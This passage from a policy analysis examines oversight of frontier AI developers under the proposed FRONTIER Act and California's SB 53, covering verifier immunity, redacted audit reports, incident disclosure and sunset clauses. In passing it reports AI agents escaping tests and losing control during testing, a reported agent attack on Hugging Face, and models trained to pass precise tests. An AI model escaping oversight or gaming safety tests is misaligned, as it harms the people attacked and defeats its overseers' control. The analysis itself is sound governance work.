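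Victims could lose even if certification made the product safer. Suppose a $5 million audit cuts the harm a large developer causes from $50 million a year to $25 million. Society saves $20 million after paying for the audit. But before certification the developer compensated victims for the $50 million, and afterwards it has immunity, so victims bear the remaining $25 million themselves. A legislature could keep most of the benefit by requiring the audit and leaving liability alone. The developer would then pay $30 million a year instead of $50 million, so it would have a reason to accept the audit without immunity.

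Liability is much less reliable for catastrophes. A developer worth $20 million that causes $2 billion of damage can pay only 1 percent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Victims may also struggle to prove which model contributed to an attack. And a lawsuit comes only after harm that an audit might have prevented. Lawsuits can't replace checks on the most dangerous models, but they put useful pressure on companies that are too small for audits or whose auditors miss something.

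### Immunity for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would give a safe harbour to the licensed private bodies (IVOs) that judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are adequate, but not to the developers themselves. Section 5(q) would make an IVO immune, under state and federal law, from claims over losses caused by a catastrophe involving a model it assessed while licensed.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The act borrows its definition of wilful misconduct, which excludes even extreme carelessness, from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. To meet it, an IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

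A victim who sues an IVO must do so in federal court and prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The IVO can ask the judge to dismiss the case before it hands over any documents, which is where evidence of intent would be. The public can't obtain the IVO's reports through freedom of information requests, and the public versions may contain redactions. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's rules can't be liable for wilful misconduct.

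The exception also doesn't cover property damage, even though the act treats more than $1 billion of such damage as a catastrophe even if nobody is hurt. If an AI system destroyed $5 billion of equipment in a cyberattack, the owners couldn't recover anything from an IVO that had deliberately lied about the system's safety. They could still sue the developer under state law, and the Under Secretary could revoke the IVO's licence, but neither would make the IVO compensate them.

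Some protection from liability is reasonable because an IVO might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and then face claims for billions. Insurers might refuse to cover it, and qualified organisations might not apply for licences. The largest developers could then go without licensed verification.

That argument supports a cap on liability better than near-total immunity. An IVO with $50 million in assets can't pay a $5 billion judgment, so a $50 million cap would take little money away from victims. The IVO would still have an incentive to be careful, and insurers could work out what they might have to pay. Congress could require each IVO to carry that much insurance and make each IVO liable for gross negligence, including when the only harm is to property. A reasonable mistake still wouldn't bankrupt an honest IVO.

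The verifiers' immunity matters more if Congress keeps the ceiling in section 9. Under the July text, a state that distrusted the federal verifiers couldn't require its own audit, and people harmed after a careless assessment couldn't sue the verifier. Trahan's floor would restore states' power to require stricter audits, but it wouldn't restore the right to sue verifiers unless Congress also changed section 5(q), because the immunity overrides state law separately.

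## Public reporting and exit criteria

The FRONTIER Act would protect careless verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, so the public would depend on somebody noticing the carelessness before it led to harm. More people can look for it if the verifiers' reports are public. If a report finds that a developer can't monitor its own AI agents, and officials do nothing when the developer releases a more capable model a month later, a journalist, a rival or a state legislator who has read the report can ask why. Comparing what an auditor found with what officials did also provides some of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires.

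A public report reaches the most readers, but the developer will have removed anything that might help a competitor or a hacker. A regulator can read the whole report, but a captured or overworked one may ignore it. Sending the full report to several enforcers makes it harder to bury while keeping its secrets from the public. If the regulator and three state attorneys general each independently had a 30 percent chance of ignoring a serious finding, the chance that all four would ignore it would be less than 1 percent. The real chance would be higher, because each might wait for another to act.

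Illinois will use all of these channels from 2028. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, large developers' audits will produce redacted summaries for the public and full reports for the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

### An adverse finding under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose a licensed verifier (IVO) reports on 1 March that a very large developer can't reliably tell when its AI agents have escaped from a test, and recommends new monitoring. Section 5 of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets the following timetable:

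| Deadline | Step | Who receives the document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO submits its report | The Under Secretary and the developer |
| 15 March | The developer describes what it has done or will do | The IVO |
| 22 March | The IVO gives its opinion of that response | The developer |
| 31 March | The developer summarises the main findings and passes on the IVO's opinion | The Under Secretary |
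| 31 March | The developer releases a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report | The public, with copies of the redacted report to federal officials and to state attorneys general who opt in |

A citizen would learn that the monitoring was inadequate and, unless the developer redacted it, what the IVO recommended, but not whether the developer agreed to follow the recommendation. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the developer's response or the IVO's opinion of it. The IVO's next report might include this, but it could be six months away.

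The public could also be left with a finding that the IVO has withdrawn. If the IVO discovers in April that a safeguard it approved in March doesn't work, nobody has to publish its supplemental report on the failure. The favourable report could stay on the developer's website uncorrected until the autumn. Congress could close both gaps by applying the 30-day publication rule to the response, the opinion and any supplemental report.

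The developer decides what to redact. It may remove information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or privacy, and it must describe and justify each redaction. The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms is worrying because adverse findings will often be about those mechanisms. A developer whose monitoring failed could argue that the exception covers the whole passage about the failure.

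Only the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and state attorneys general who have opted in can dispute a redaction, so scientists and newspapers can't. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper, and one who was too close to the industry could approve excessive redactions. For the published versions of large developers' yearly audits, section 4 doesn't provide even this way to dispute redactions.

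The bill is unclear about how much the states would see. One provision lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports IVOs submit, while another requires developers to send them redacted copies. Only the Under Secretary and the US attorney general have an express right to the full text. A state official who sees only the redacted version will struggle to judge which redactions to challenge.

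A federal freedom-of-information request wouldn't fill these gaps, because the bill exempts the reports. Someone could still ask a state attorney general for that state's copy, although state laws have their own exemptions.

Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack. But the danger may pass once the developer fixes the flaw, and the bill has no procedure for restoring a redacted passage. Congress could require developers to state an end date for each redaction, such as 90 days after the repair, and to publish the passage then.

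### What California's law has produced

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies even more on what companies choose to write. A large developer selects the standards and methods in its own safety framework, and the law then requires the company to follow them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The developer must also report the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that companies can meet this duty with the model documentation that some already published.

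SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so readers usually have only a company's own account of whether it kept its promises. A Stanford review, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

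Companies disclosed little about their testing before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve developers scores ranging from 0 to 77 percent for their commitments to share safety evaluation results. None had committed to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Anthropic has since given METR a right to publish, subject to redactions.

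The best evidence on the quality of published frameworks concerns how companies change them. Zhu (*Silent Revision*, 2026) collected every available version of the frameworks from the same number of developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. For each material change, such as a higher danger threshold or a "must" that became a "may", Zhu checked whether a reader could learn from the company's own account of the revision that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

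Companies failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the changes to their commitments, including 30 percent that they didn't mention even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 70 percent of these, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

These percentages are less certain than they look. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no second person coded them independently. Zhu's corrections mostly favoured the companies by reclassifying unannounced changes as partly announced. Many of the revisions happened before SB 53 took effect, so the study can't show whether the law improved disclosure.

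The study identifies a gap in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Both require a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, but a company can justify a revision without listing everything it altered. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its main safety policy that show every change in the text. Zhu checked one copy in full and found that it marked all five material changes, two of which the company's written summaries did not clearly identify.

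Anthropic published a list of changes to a separate framework it wrote to comply with the new laws, but withdrew the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list. A legislature could require developers to publish a marked-up copy and keep old versions online, at almost no cost to them.

SB 53 gives the public even less information about accidents. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that public records laws don't apply to these reports and that the office publishes only anonymous yearly totals. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. An attack that damages only computers may therefore go unreported, unless it meets another part of the definition.

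The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition and shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but it would keep the reports confidential. From 2028 the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president an anonymized yearly summary, which the bill doesn't require anyone to publish. Even if the summary became public, readers couldn't tell from a total of 80 incidents whether one company had caused 75 of them.

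On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Bonta accuses OpenAI in the complaint of responding to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major developer has found. No court has tested the allegations.

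Bonta relied on California's general laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would probably leave those laws in place. If Bonta's account is right, the state had not learned what it needed to know from a year of mandatory disclosure, and it still needed the power to investigate.

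*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 by a team led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It concludes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended cutting the law's 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

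### Disclosure by the regulator

Reports about developers show what officials knew, but not who tried to influence them. The packers' role in the 1906 meat inspection law is unusually well documented because they made their demands to a congressional committee. A developer's private call to the Commerce Department might leave no public record. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary power over thresholds, licences and redactions, but doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish a list of meetings.

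The White House office that reviews draft regulations already publishes a log of its meetings with outside groups about them, listing the date, topic and attendees. A similar log for the Under Secretary would let outsiders compare a company's visits with later changes to a draft rule. Influence would still be hard to prove, since officials sometimes change a rule because a company has pointed out a real mistake. Publishing the documents that visitors bring would help distinguish influence from legitimate corrections, because other experts could check the company's claims.

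Staff who move between government and industry create a related problem. *Trust but Verify* lists its contributors' later jobs. One writer joined Anthropic, an adviser joined OpenAI, and another writer went to the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. None of these moves shows that anyone slanted the advice, and employers in such a small field have few other places to recruit. But an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid offending it, and a new employee may bring confidential information from their old job, as happened when KPMG hired staff from the board that inspected it.

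Federal ethics law generally stops senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year, but it usually lets them accept a job with a company they regulated. The FRONTIER Act adds nothing to these rules. Congress could adapt a California rule for auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an auditor can't assign someone to an audit if that person was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

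A similar rule for the Under Secretary's staff could keep recent industry employees out of decisions about their old employer and make staff wait before taking industry jobs. A long ban would make it harder to hire engineers, who can earn far more at a developer. A short ban with public disclosure of job offers would deter fewer recruits. The office should also publish its funding sources, including the registration fees that large developers would pay.

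### When a restriction should end

Exit criteria are conditions, stated in advance, under which a rule, restriction or licence ends. Legislators can use them to end a rule for a whole industry, lift a restriction on one company, revoke a verifier's licence, or let a developer change verifiers. Without such conditions, officials can keep a restriction on a company they dislike or lift it early for one they favour, and nobody can show that they departed from a standard. The FRONTIER Act already lists six grounds for revoking a verifier's licence.

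The bill also requires every emergency order against a developer to state the criteria for rescinding it. If the developer could remove the danger through corrective action, the order must describe that action. The Secretary of Commerce must rescind the order once the developer meets the criteria, or once lifting the restriction would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can apply for rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

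This rule's value depends on how precisely the Secretary writes the criteria. A criterion such as "until the model is safe" would leave the decision entirely to the Secretary, while "until two evaluators have each run 1,000 trials in which no agent escaped" would give the developer a target and let outsiders check the result. But a developer may train its model to pass a precise test without making it safer elsewhere. The Secretary could reduce that risk by publishing the standard but keeping the exact trials secret.

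A Secretary friendly to the developer could still lift an order before the developer met the criteria by finding that the risk had passed. The bill requires the Secretary to publish written reasons for a rescission, so critics could compare them with the original order. It doesn't require publication when the Secretary refuses to rescind an order. The Secretary could also avoid explaining an early change of mind about a provisional order by letting the order lapse after 45 days.

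California's proposed shutdown power would create a fuller record. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passes. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. The proposal still needs the legislature's approval.

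### Changing verifiers

A developer with good reasons to leave its IVO, such as slow work, high fees or poor expertise, may stay if a new IVO would have to repeat a year of tests. Officials may also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if its clients would have to start again. Portability, which lets valid evidence move from one IVO to the next, would make both switching and revocation easier.

It would also make it easier for a developer to leave a strict IVO for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to keep their reports and supporting materials for five years, but it doesn't require them to give them to a successor or explain why the relationship ended. American securities law handles a similar problem with financial auditors. A public company that changes auditors must disclose any serious disagreements with the former auditor, which then states publicly whether it accepts the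 company's account.

Congress could apply the same approach to IVOs. When a developer switches IVOs, the outgoing one would send its test records and unresolved recommendations to the new one and to the Under Secretary. The new IVO could reuse the tests after repeating a random sample of them, but would have to give written reasons before dropping a recommendation. This would let developers leave a slow or expensive IVO without letting them escape inconvenient findings.

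### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such clause. It requires the Under Secretary to review the safety framework rules and the coverage thresholds every year, but these reviews don't end anything by themselves. An official who runs a programme also has a reason to conclude that it is useful.

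The Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that is probably the closest American case to proven capture, ended on a fixed date. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the board's control over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and abolished the board at the start of 1985. The Department of Transportation took over its remaining duties. The FAA continued to regulate safety throughout, so Congress removed a barrier to competition without removing the safety rules.

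The closure of the Civil Aeronautics Board is good evidence that fixed dates can help to close a captured agency, because anyone who wanted to save the board had to persuade Congress to act. It is weaker evidence for routine sunset reviews, because Congress had already decided to deregulate the airlines after years of hearings, and Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the board, supported the change. The dates put that decision into effect, but they don't show that a periodic review would have discovered the problem in the previous forty years.

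An expiry date can also end a rule that hardly anyone wants to end. The federal programme that set security standards for plants holding dangerous chemicals expired in July 2023. The House had voted almost unanimously to extend it, and the industry's main trade association wanted this too, but one senator blocked quick approval in the Senate. An industry that opposed a rule could end it more easily this way, because it would know years ahead when to lobby and would only need to delay the renewal.

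The more times a safety law must be renewed, the more likely it is to lapse at some point, even if it works well. If a law expires every five years and each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing, it has only a 41 percent chance of surviving four renewals.

If Congress does nothing, an outdated rule that protects incumbents stays in force unless it has an expiry date, and a useful safety rule lapses if it has one. Congress could therefore set expiry dates for the provisions that shield companies and leave the safety duties in force until it votes to change them. In the FRONTIER Act, the provisions that expire would include the verifiers' immunity from lawsuits and any ban on stricter state laws. The industry would then have to ask Congress to renew them, and its opponents could demand evidence that the federal system worked.

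This would give companies less certainty, since a deadlocked Congress might let a national standard lapse, allowing conflicting state laws to return. A long first term, such as seven years, would reduce that uncertainty while still requiring a vote.

The safety duties also need a way to end, or they could become the kind of barrier that Stigler described. An independent body could review them every few years against published criteria, such as whether the audits still find serious problems and whether the rules have kept out new developers. If the body recommended repeal, Congress would have to vote by a fixed date, but the duties would continue if the vote failed or never took place. Section 7 already requires Congress's investigative office to report every year on the market for verifiers, and Congress could expand that report to cover the safety duties.
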